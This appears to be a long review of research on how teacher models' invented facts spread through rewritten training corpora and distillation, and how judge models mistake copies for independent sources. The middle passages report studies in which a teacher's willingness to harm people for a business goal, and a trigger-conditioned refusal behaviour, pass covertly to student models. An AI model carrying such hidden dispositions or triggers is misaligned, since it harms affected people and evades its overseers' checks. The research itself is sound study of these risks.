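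Krestnikov originally proposed that a model might favour whichever set of answers takes less space to store, since it has to memorise random errors one at a time but can store a false rule compactly. If so, false rules with more constants should be easier to resist, because they take more space. Krestnikov tested rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants. The right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared only with the wrong answer in the corpus, but it didn't rise when it was compared with every answer the rule could have given. The apparent effect came from models that hadn't learned the rule and were spreading their guesses across those answers, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

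Whether the model could learn to predict the error did make a difference. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer's share was about 55% to 57% when the wrong answers were random, but 43% to 45% when a digit visible in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The right answer was still more probable than that wrong one, and the drop may reflect lower confidence in the right answer rather than a shift towards the false ones.

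A teacher that always wrongly names Carrow as the designer of the Marrowick Bridge makes a coherent error, and so does one that credits him with every steel bridge in the county, because the student can learn either pattern. In the experiment closest to this case, Krestnikov changed the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that Paris, for example, always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text assigned the true version a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for it.

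Errors about who designed the bridge may be less likely to cancel out than errors in the maths problems. A model can learn the rules behind correct solutions from other problems, but it can't work out who designed a particular bridge from the rules of engineering. Even the modest preference for right answers over random errors may therefore not exist for such facts. This is an inference, because Krestnikov could not measure that preference properly on ordinary text.

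Some evidence suggests that false rules can be hard to learn. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to teach three models systematic misconceptions. When the training examples left out the worked steps, the models acquired the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even with up to 1,600 examples. A student that sees only wrong final answers may not work out the rule behind them. This difficulty is less likely to stop a student from learning Carrow's name, which doesn't require learning a procedure.

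### Facts that appear only once

Cancelling errors can't help much with a fact that appears only once, because there is no other mention to compare it with. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that such facts also affect how often a model invents facts. Their theorem applies to statements that a model generates freely. It covers arbitrary facts, such as who designed a bridge, but not facts that follow from a rule, such as the answer to a sum.

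The argument starts with a method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 30% of the documents in a corpus contain a fact that appears in no other document, then roughly 30% of new documents from the same source will contain a new fact. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, must therefore assign about 30% of its probability to statements that aren't in the corpus. It has no way to separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

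Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, give the result as

h ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here h is the rate at which the model generates false statements. M is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by the number of documents, n. C is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies when statements with similar probabilities are grouped. m is larger when false statements outnumber true ones by more, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million documents and δ at 5%, the last term is only about 0.005, and the term with m is usually negligible. If M is 30% and C is 5%, at least about 24.5% of what the model generates will be false.

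The theorem assumes that each document contains one statement, that documents are independent samples, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and that the training text contains no false statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds that the theorem counts statements by meaning, so twenty paraphrases count as one statement seen twenty times.

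Miao and Kearns trained simple models, which predict each item from the previous one, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invented facts rose from almost 0% to about 50%. The researchers then finetuned four older language models on biographies of invented people. In one run, 28% of the facts appeared only once, and the researchers repeated 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end. Invented facts fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same.

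In two GPT-2 models, which share their basic design with most current chatbots, repeating examples early in training reduced invention by 8% to 10%, while repeating them late made it worse. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it guesses less often. They warn that the model may then bring up those facts too readily, and advise developers to check carefully which examples they repeat.

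A teacher model repeats whatever it has written, true or false. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, each document contains one claim. 300 of these claims appear only once, and the teacher invented 20 of those 300. The developer expands each of the 300 documents into twenty versions and leaves the rest alone.

| | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 6,700 |
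| Claims that appear once | 300 | 0 |
| Once-seen share | 30% | 0% |
| Documents with an invented claim | 20 (2%) | 400 (6%) |

Having twenty versions of each document greatly improves the once-seen share, but it adds no information about the world and no support for any claim, because the versions aren't independent samples. Carrow's name no longer looks rare, even though it still comes from a single guess.

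A student trained on the larger corpus might still produce fewer false statements overall, because making up fewer new facts could outweigh repeating the teacher's invented ones. But the remaining errors would be harder to notice. A student that has seen a designer's name once will often give different names when asked several times, which is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. After enough restatements, it will name Carrow every time. None of these experiments tested this, and twenty restatements may be too few to have this effect in a large corpus.

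A student can also pick up overconfidence directly from the teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) finds that students that got worse after distillation gave fluent but false answers, mostly to questions that required factual knowledge. The proposed explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that the teachers' training had rewarded guessing and the students inherited the habit.

Discouraging a model from going beyond what it has seen can reduce the number of correct discoveries it makes. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose new materials and DNA sequences, and found that including more facts that appeared only once in the training data led to more correct discoveries.

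### What distillation studies show about inherited errors

The studies so far mostly used planted errors or simple models. *HuluOPD* (2026) measures inherited mistakes more directly, in two students trained by specialist medical models without an answer key. On questions that both teacher and student got wrong, the two students chose the teacher's wrong option 55% and 44% of the time before training, and 72% and 65% of the time afterwards. The students also became more accurate wherever the teacher had been ahead, so an average score would show only the benefit.

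A score based on final answers can also miss errors in the reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation made medical models more accurate on exam questions but made the factual claims in their explanations less reliable. Training another model on those explanations would expose it to more false claims alongside the correct answers.

Whether a student picks up a teacher's rare error can depend on the training objective. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted a fault in a teacher that made it cut 2.25% of its lists short after the seventh item. It then trained students with either forward KL, which penalises a student for giving too little probability to outputs the teacher produces, or reverse KL, which penalises it for producing outputs the teacher rarely produces. Students trained with forward KL made the error in about 1.5% of samples, while those trained with reverse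 KL made it in none of 6,400.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found a similar difference for facts. Students trained with forward KL learned the numbers in the teacher's lookup tables, while those trained with reverse KL learned to set out the steps perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong. Ordinary training on a teacher's text has the same objective as forward KL, so a rewritten corpus probably passes on both facts and rare errors. This is an inference, because the students in both experiments trained on their own outputs and the teacher supplied only probabilities.

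Some properties pass to a student through text that doesn't mention them. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of one teacher, one more willing to risk harming people to meet a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and general knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained students from other model families on these answers, then gave the students business decisions to make. One student, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after training on the cautious teacher's answers, but 31% of the time after training on the other teacher's.

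The difference remained even when a third model paraphrased the answers before training. Much of it came from about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the difference by 29% in one student and 59% in another. The effect was weaker with a different family of teachers and was barely present in one student.

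A corpus builder who checks every answer for accuracy therefore can't be sure that the student learns only what the answers say. This doesn't mean that a student could learn Carrow's name from correct solutions to physics problems. Tang and Yen tested a general disposition that could influence word choice almost anywhere, whereas a false belief about one bridge would affect very little other text. A teacher's willingness to guess is more like a disposition and might pass to the student in this way, but Tang and Yen didn't test it.

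In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that some properties pass from teacher to student much more easily than others. They trained teachers on benchmark questions and then trained students on the teachers' output on unrelated tasks. Training on ordinary written answers raised the students' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 4.8 points on average. Even training on lists of numbers written by the teachers raised them by 3.2 points.

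A control with one student weakens the result for number lists. Lists from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA raised the student's score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for lists from the teacher that had. That 1.5-point difference is only three questions on the 198-question test, and most of the experiments were run only once. The difference was larger for ordinary written answers (5 points) and on an easier science benchmark (8 points).

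Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request containing a secret trigger. The teachers did so at least 98% of the time, but students trained on their text refused less than 2% of the time on average, no more often than before training. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities refused far more often, up to 85.5% of the time. Text passes on a conditional behaviour poorly if the text never includes the condition. By the same reasoning, a teacher's false belief about the Marrowick Bridge should do little harm until the teacher writes about the bridge.

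Leakage of test answers from teacher to student is usually small. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* (ICLR 2026) re-examined data laundering, Mansurov and colleagues' term for the covert transfer of benchmark knowledge. Across eight classification benchmarks, a student gained less from a teacher that had seen the test than from seeing the test itself, and the gain from the teacher was statistically significant on only two. That gain grew when the researchers made the training data less like the test.

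This is reassuring about benchmark scores but is weak evidence about false claims in a rewritten corpus. In those experiments the student never saw the test items, so it could learn about them only indirectly, through the teacher's answers to other questions. When a teacher writes that Carrow designed the Marrowick Bridge, the student trains on the false claim itself, which is closer to training on the test items than to learning from a teacher that has seen them.

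## Whether language models tell copies from independent reports

Developers use language models as judges to choose which documents and claims go into a training corpus. Suppose a judge reads six texts about the Marrowick Bridge and approves the claim that Edwin Carrow designed it because all six agree. If one teacher model wrote all six, the judge has mistaken repetitions of the teacher's guess for independent support before the student begins training on them.

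A model acting as a judge can compare the texts in its prompt, which a student model can't do during training. The same model might therefore handle copies well as a judge but badly as a student, so experiments on one role don't establish how it behaves in the other.

### One report and three reprints

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested four judges on 80 false claims about invented people, such as that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The judges couldn't know anything about these people, and without a report they accepted at most 1% of the claims. The researchers then added one-sentence reports from invented newspapers and asked whether each claim was true or false. The table gives the share of lies that each judge accepted:

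| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

By the Bayesian standard, an exact copy adds no evidence, so a judge should accept as many claims after three copies as after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far more after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after a single report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer false claims after ten copies than after three, which Metales and colleagues don't explain. They ruled out prompt length as the cause for phi4,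 since it still accepted 93% when three copies were mixed with seven reports about other subjects.

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies. They had little to go on except the reports.

The results for different wordings are the most worrying for a rewritten corpus. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed somewhat cautious about identical texts, but it accepted every lie when three outlets worded it differently. A teacher's rewrites nearly always differ in wording, so that caution would rarely help. In fairness, nothing in the prompt ruled out that the differently worded reports came from three different reporters.

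A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story meant that they were not independent. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with it, including all the true claims about invented people. It should have accepted about 64%, as it did with a single report. It evidently treated the note as a warning about the claim. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is easier to defend. A developer who allows a judge model to answer only true or false may lose many good claims this way.

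The note worked less well on differently worded reports. When it described them as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the lies, and Flash and phi4 accepted nearly all of them. A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked better than the note for Llama 3.2, which accepted 42% of the lies, and Flash, which accepted 49%, but it didn't help with phi4 either. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise any judge's acceptance rate.

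The names of the outlets also had a large effect. When all three copies came from the same newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 was apparently responding to the number of different outlet names. That number is a poor guide to independence in a synthetic corpus, where one teacher can produce an encyclopedia entry, a tutorial and a news article from the same page.

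Judge models tended to reject false claims that contradicted their existing knowledge. When shown three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 24% of such claims, up from 7% with no report. It accepted real changes to known facts about as rarely (20%, up from 5%). As with student models, the risk of accepting false claims is greatest for obscure subjects.

### From the judge to the student

Metales and colleagues then connected judges to a student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that kept learning from a simulated 30-day stream of news. Each run included 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine changes to facts the student knew, and 171 lies, about half of which contradicted known facts. Each lie appeared first in one report and then in ten copies of it. The judge saw either all the reports of a claim so far, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each chain of copies that a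 simulated detector had found.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports shown | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | Lies about invented people absorbed, all reports shown | Lies about invented people absorbed, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 78% | 48% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 83% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 87% | 75% |

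Removing copies helped most with the judges that had been swayed by repetition. It did little for Flash, which had already made up its mind after the first report. The cost was small, at most 4.2 percentage points of accepted truths on average. (The absorbed shares are higher than the accepted ones because they leave out the lies about known facts, which the judges were better at rejecting.)

Repetition had much less effect on the student. Without a judge, a student trained on every copy learned 86% of the lies about invented people, and one trained only on the first report of each claim learned 83%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In this experiment, the copies did harm by leading the judge to accept the lie.

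One mention in a web-scale corpus may not be enough for a model to learn a claim. "First report" here means that the student accepted the claim once, but it usually saw the claim more than once. Training ran for eight steps of 16 examples on each batch of 16 reports and 32 replayed claims, so the student saw each item two or three times on average, and it could see an accepted claim again in later replays. The claims were also single sentences in a very short training run. In the pretraining experiment by Lu and Zhang, small models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer. The two results are consistent if the number of copies matters only until the student has learned a claim.

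Rules that simply count did badly. Accepting a claim after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the truths, since true claims often had just one or two reports. Accepting a claim after two chains still let in 57% of copied lies. The detector missed each copy with a probability of 8%, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. With ten copies, the chance of at least one miss is

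1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

so a more prolific copier has a better chance of getting through. The same rule also rejected half of the truths, because they came from only one source.

### Detecting copies by their words and their names

All of this depends on finding the copies, usually by comparing wording. Metales and colleagues broke each article into overlapping runs of five words. For each pair of articles, they divided the number of runs the two shared by the number of distinct runs in the two combined, and linked the pair if the result was at least about 0.6. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, this method linked 18.9% of articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the links they inspected were wire stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

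The method found 92% of reprints that had been lightly cut and edited. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reworded 200 articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and number, the method linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. Ordinary deduplication also looks for shared wording, so it would probably leave most of a teacher's paraphrases in a corpus as separate documents.

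A rewrite changes the words but tends to keep the names and numbers, whereas a second reporter usually finds another witness or another figure. Metales and colleagues turned this into a score for a later report r against an earlier one o:

novelty = (items in r that are not in o) / (items in r)

The items are names, dates, amounts and quotations, and the test marks r as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. If a rewrite of an article about the Marrowick Bridge contains ten items and two are new, its novelty is 0.2 and the test marks it as a copy of the original. If six are new, the test counts it as a separate source.

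| Kind of text | Share marked as a copy |
|---|---|
| phi4's rewrites | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's rewrites | 90% |
| Llama 3.2's rewrites | 81% |
| phi4's rewrites with a few invented details added | 74% |
| Articles that journalists derived from a common source | 17% (11 of 63) |
| Independent reports of the same event | 1% (1 of 100) |

The test rarely merges independent reports, but it misses most articles by journalists who started from the same press release or agency story and added material of their own. This is a serious weakness on a rewritten corpus because a teacher that elaborates also adds names and figures. Even three or four invented details per article noticeably lowered the detection rate. Text that a program like EntiGraph generates about pairs of entities may share only a few names with any other text from the same page. Nobody has tried the test on such text, but it would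 probably do worse than 74%. A developer who controls the pipeline can avoid the problem by recording each text's origin when the teacher writes it.

Other measures didn't solve this. Metales and colleagues tested how often each detector rated a random copy as more copy-like than a random independent report. Guessing would score 50%. On rewrites by phi4, the novelty score reached 98%, and so did an old method that compares word frequencies. On articles that journalists had derived from a common source, detectors based on names and numbers scored only 61% to 63%. Detectors based on shared runs of words scored highest, at 90%, because some journalists keep long passages from the source.

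The researchers ran both detectors together on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. Showing phi4 only one report per chain cut the share of reworded lies it accepted from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriter had invented details. It also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 points with phi4 and by 10 points with Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims too. Acceptance of lies copied verbatim fell from 57% to 9%, but that result is partly circular because the same text detector had found those chains. The judges also read only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name, so results could differ with whole articles.

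None of the detectors helped against what Metales and colleagues call collusion, where two sources agree on a lie in advance without copying each other. With or without the detectors, phi4 accepted about 60% of these lies. Two texts from separate runs of one teacher could also get past the detectors if both name Carrow, because neither text copies the other.

### Problems with an exact answer

The judges in these experiments were far behind the best models of late 2026, and a judge's yes or no doesn't show how much weight it gave each report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) addressed both problems with puzzles that have an exact answer. Each puzzle has a hidden fact that is either 0 or 1, and two sources that each issue three reports about it. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. Errors in reports from the same source have a correlation of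 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt gives the model all these numbers and identifies which reports share a source, and the model replies with a probability.

Suppose both values start out equally likely and all six reports say 1. If the reports are independent, the odds are (0.65/0.35)⁶, or 41 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If each source's reports are copies, there are only two independent reports, and the probability is 0.78. A model that ignores the correlation will give the same answer in both cases.

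Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got essentially every puzzle right. Their answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did not discount enough. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, how many the effective-number formula gives, and how many Haiku treated them as:

| Correlation | Exact value | Effective-number formula | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
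|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

At a correlation of 1, Haiku counted three copies as almost three sources. The open models Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B counted them as 3.4 and 5.5 sources, respectively. GPT-6 Luna made a different mistake by mostly staying close to the starting probability, regardless of the reports' content.

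Model size may not explain this difference, because the settings differed too. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had their reasoning modes switched off. When Shao and colleagues told Haiku not to show any working, the number of its answers matching the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. They ran this test later, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a judge should be allowed to work through the calculation.

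Shao and colleagues tested a common remedy for double counting by telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, but it made their answers worse wherever the correlation was below 1, because they discarded evidence they had been weighing correctly. Haiku's answers improved at correlations of 0.6 and 1 and got worse at 0 and 0.3. The instruction therefore suits a model that weighs evidence poorly when the reports are real copies. It is a poor choice for a model that weighs evidence well, or for reports that share a source but also contain some information of their own.

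*Copies or Sources?* (2026), by Gao, Li and colleagues, also measures how models count restated evidence against an exact standard, using material that ranges from copies to model-written summaries. Shao and colleagues cite its finding that statements about where documents came from can have the side effect of weakening the influence of documents that are not copies. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or about 4% to 11% in odds. This is small for one document but could add up over many.

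The strongest models can adjust for dependence between reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes it in numbers, but real corpora don't supply those numbers. In a follow-up on about a third of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers for dependence with one of four verbal levels. Opus and Sol still gave less weight to more dependent reports, but only 319 and 435 of their 998 answers, respectively, matched the exact probability. The prompt still told them which reports shared a source.

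### When the judge has to notice the shared origin

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models take a shared origin into account when nobody points it out. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, which are dependent evidence even though their texts differ. In one test, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the first piece of evidence was the main paper from the STRIVE trial. The researchers then added either a later analysis of the same trial or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

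When GPT-5.5 was asked directly which of the two papers was independent, it was right in all ten attempts. In separate sessions, it was given the second STRIVE paper and asked to assess the combined evidence, and it marked the paper as independent corroboration all five times. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. GPT-5.5 recognised exact repeats as duplicates, so it failed only when the second text was different, as rewritten documents are.

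Instructions to group the papers by trial largely prevented this error in GPT-5.5. In two further tests, it made the error in four out of five attempts without the instructions and in none with them, and it still gave credit to the independent paper. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instructions. The study used only five sets of papers for this question, so it shows that the error occurs but not how common it is.

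A larger study found models more sensitive to whether reports came from the same observation. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which messengers pass on observers' reports. They measured how far a model's choice between two answers changed when two messengers relayed separate observations rather than the same one. The choice shifted by 75 percentage points in GPT-5.4, 59 in Qwen3.5-27B and 42 in GPT-6 Sol. Merely repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choice by 2 points.

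Language models don't always tell copies from independent reports. In another set of these scenarios, which also varied the observers' track records and the quality of the evidence, independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choice by less than 1 point. Track records shifted it by 100 points in a related test, so the model may have decided by those and ignored the rest. The scenarios also traced each message back to its observation, while a judge of a rewritten corpus sees six articles about a bridge with no record of where each one got its information.

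The evidence so far suggests that strong models reliably give dependent reports less weight when a prompt states the dependence and asks for a calculation. They sometimes notice unstated dependence themselves, but GPT-5.5 failed to apply a relationship that it could identify when asked. None of these experiments tested how far the strongest models of late 2026 treat differently worded texts from one teacher as independent reports when they aren't told where the texts came from.

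Even a perfect judge could not always tell copies from independent reports by reading them. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that a reader can always recover which texts share an origin only if no two possible histories would produce the same visible text. For example, two articles that name Carrow could be the work of two historians or of one teacher model, and if the words would be the same in both cases, a reader cannot tell which it was from the words alone.

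The layout of a prompt can also make one source look like several. Liu and colleagues took 160 words of evidence from one document and showed them to four small open models either as one record or as four. The words and their order were the same, but splitting them raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Cutting long documents into passages before showing them to a judge model may therefore make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

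A judge might be better at telling copies from independent reports if it had to list the separate origins of a claim before ruling on it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a similar benefit with coin tosses. They showed nine open models the results of 64 tosses and measured how strongly the models held their estimate against new tosses. The 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when listed one by one, and of 9 to 151 when summarized as totals of heads and tails. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When a model first wrote the totals in its reasoning, the tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67, whether they were listed or summarized. However, coin tosses are much easier to count than sources, and the models also followed the written total when it was wrong.

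### People double-count too

People make similar mistakes. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) that many participants in their experiments treated overlapping signals as separate, even though most could do the necessary arithmetic. Drawing their attention to the overlap made a large difference, much as the grouping instructions did for GPT-5.5.

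Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) that participants were as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one primary source as when each article had its own. This was true even right after participants had said that agreement between independent sources was more believable. Replacing a model judge with a human reviewer therefore won't solve the problem unless the reviewer can see, and is asked to consider, where each text came from.

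### A judge that finds the teacher's error plausible

Even a judge that counts perfectly can be too easily convinced by the one source that remains. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, giving each a proposed answer from a tool, a user or another source. They describe the result with this formula:

p(y) ∝ q(y)ʷ × exp(φ(y))

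Here q(y) is the probability the model gave to answer y before it saw the proposal, and p(y) is the probability afterwards. The term φ is the proposal's effect on the answer it proposes, and is zero for every other answer. The exponent w is the weight given to the model's earlier probabilities. It would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian but was between 0.20 and 0.65 in arithmetic problems, so the models gave their earlier probabilities too little weight. Those probabilities still mattered, however. Of two equally wrong answers, the one to which a model had initially given a higher probability was more persuasive.

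Suppose a judge initially finds Carrow twenty times as likely as some other engineer. With w at 0.4, the same push leaves Carrow's odds about 3.3 times (20⁰·⁴) as high as the other engineer's would have been. If the judge and the teacher learned from similar text, the judge will often find the teacher's made-up names plausible too. A model from the same family is therefore a risky choice of judge, though Kawada and Kellis didn't test this on rewritten corpora.

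A careful judge would trust a source less when it makes a claim of a kind it often gets wrong. Suppose a teacher correctly names Carrow as the engineer for 80% of his bridges. If it also names him for 20% of other people's bridges, the likelihood ratio is 4, meaning it is 4 times as likely to name him when the bridge is his as when it isn't. If it wrongly names him for only 1% of them, the ratio is 80. To make this adjustment, the judge has to know which errors the teacher tends to make, and these are harder to notice if the judge tends to make them too.

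Asking the judge to check a claim first may not be enough either. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, but adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. The check and the solution came from separate trials, as in the study of clinical papers. A pipeline that checks claims should therefore remove those that fail, instead of relying on the model to take the verdict into account.

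## Choosing a way to rewrite and checking what was added

A developer can limit the false claims in a rewritten corpus by choosing a method that makes the teacher add fewer of them, and then checking the claims it still adds. Choosing the method first reduces the number of claims to check. But most published comparisons rank methods by the student's average benchmark score, which is a poor measure of how many false claims the teacher added.

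### Restate or elaborate

Niklaus and colleagues made the widest comparison of prompts. A teacher with 1 billion parameters rewrote the same collection of educational web pages with each prompt. A student with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half natural. The scores are averages over twelve benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training text | Student's score |
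|---|---|
| The educational pages, not rewritten | 11.82 |
| The best natural web text they tried | 13.77 |
| Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Guided rewriting, as in REWIRE | 13.72 |
| Continuation of the page | 13.73 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| FAQ | 14.45 |
| Questions and answers about the page | 14.58 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 |
| Maths problem with a solution | 15.31 |

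Guided rewriting and continuation give the teacher the most freedom to add content, but they only matched good natural text, while changing the format helped more. The prompts for tutorials and tables don't forbid additions, so this doesn't prove that additions are useless. Niklaus and colleagues also warn that some of the gain may come from training text that resembles the tests.

The best evidence for elaboration comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared their guided rewrites with Wikipedia-style paraphrases that another team had made from web pages of middling quality. When each set was mixed with the same natural text, a 1-billion-parameter student averaged 29.9 over 22 tasks with the guided rewrites and 28.5 with the paraphrases. A 3-billion-parameter student averaged 37.5 and 36.8, using the better of two mixing ratios for each set. The advantages are small, and the two sets of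 rewrites came from different pages and different teachers.

Restating can also teach a student more facts. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Moonshot AI model, describes prompts that vary the style and perspective of a text while keeping its facts. The developers tested this on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. An early version of the model scored 23.76% after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over one rephrasing, and 28.94% after one pass over each of ten rephrasings. A single rephrasing accounted for 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained. The developers rephrased each text in their other large collections at most twice, which also limits how many copies of an error one page can produce.

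A developer who cannot check additions should therefore have the teacher restate the source in a few different formats. Elaboration makes sense when the teacher knows the subject well or the developer can give it reliable texts to draw on.

Elaborating from memory would be unwise for a subject like Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,042 questions without internet access. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or didn't exist. Relevance and correctness were negatively correlated, so a filter that rewards relevant-sounding text could favor incorrect text. Because a teacher model writes prose,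 a high multiple-choice score is a poor reason to trust what it adds.

### How much source text to supply

A teacher model tends to invent facts when the source text gives it too little information. *Where Does the Signal Live?* describes an audit of 501 medical web texts and their rewrites. A judge model flagged invented facts, and the researchers reviewed the flags by hand and found most of them justified.

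*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) reports that when the source was thin or jumbled, the teacher sometimes invented a fluent clinical story. The teacher also turned some cautious statements into confident ones and reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. A minimum length wouldn't keep out all thin or jumbled sources, because a long page of scattered phrases may contain very little information. Discarding these pages is safer than having the teacher rewrite them.

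With long documents, teachers tend to make the opposite error and leave things out. Kimi K2's developers split them into segments, had the teacher rewrite the segments in order with the surrounding context preserved, and joined the results. The context helps keep caveats with their claims.

If the aim is to add background, the developer can supply that too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 116 works, distinguishes methods that give a model new information, such as a search, from methods that only change how it uses what it has. Telling a teacher to think harder about the Marrowick Bridge is the second kind, so it can't supply the designer's name. Giving the teacher a page from a register of bridges might provide it, and a checker could then compare the claim with the register.

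### Small teacher or large, one or several

A small teacher is usually enough, judging by benchmark scores. When Niklaus and colleagues trained 6.2-billion-parameter students on maths rewrites, the students scored 14.39 with a 270-million-parameter teacher, 16.85 with 1 billion, 17.06 with 12 billion and 16.69 with 27 billion. Guided rewriting was an exception and gained moderately from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Datology AI found that the benefit of a larger teacher levelled off between 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that teachers larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training text.

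However, small teachers can be very unfaithful to the source text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model turned 1,000 documents into questions and answers, and a judge model rated 57% of the answers as wrong or unsupported by the document. Niklaus and colleagues didn't use this teacher, but the result shows why developers shouldn't infer accuracy from studies of teacher size that measure only benchmark scores.

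One remedy is to train the teacher with a reward for staying faithful to the source text. The reward has to be explicit, because training the same model for quality alone made its paraphrases less faithful.

A small teacher also needs less computing time. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter teacher needed about 352,000 hours on H100 processors to write 400 billion tokens. Their own 1.7-billion-parameter teacher wrote 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours. A developer could use some of the time saved to check what the teacher added.

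Using several teachers adds variety, which seems to help the student. Niklaus and colleagues found that one teacher, Qwen3, followed the maths format perfectly but opened 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word. SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its openings and lengths varied more, and students learned more from its text.
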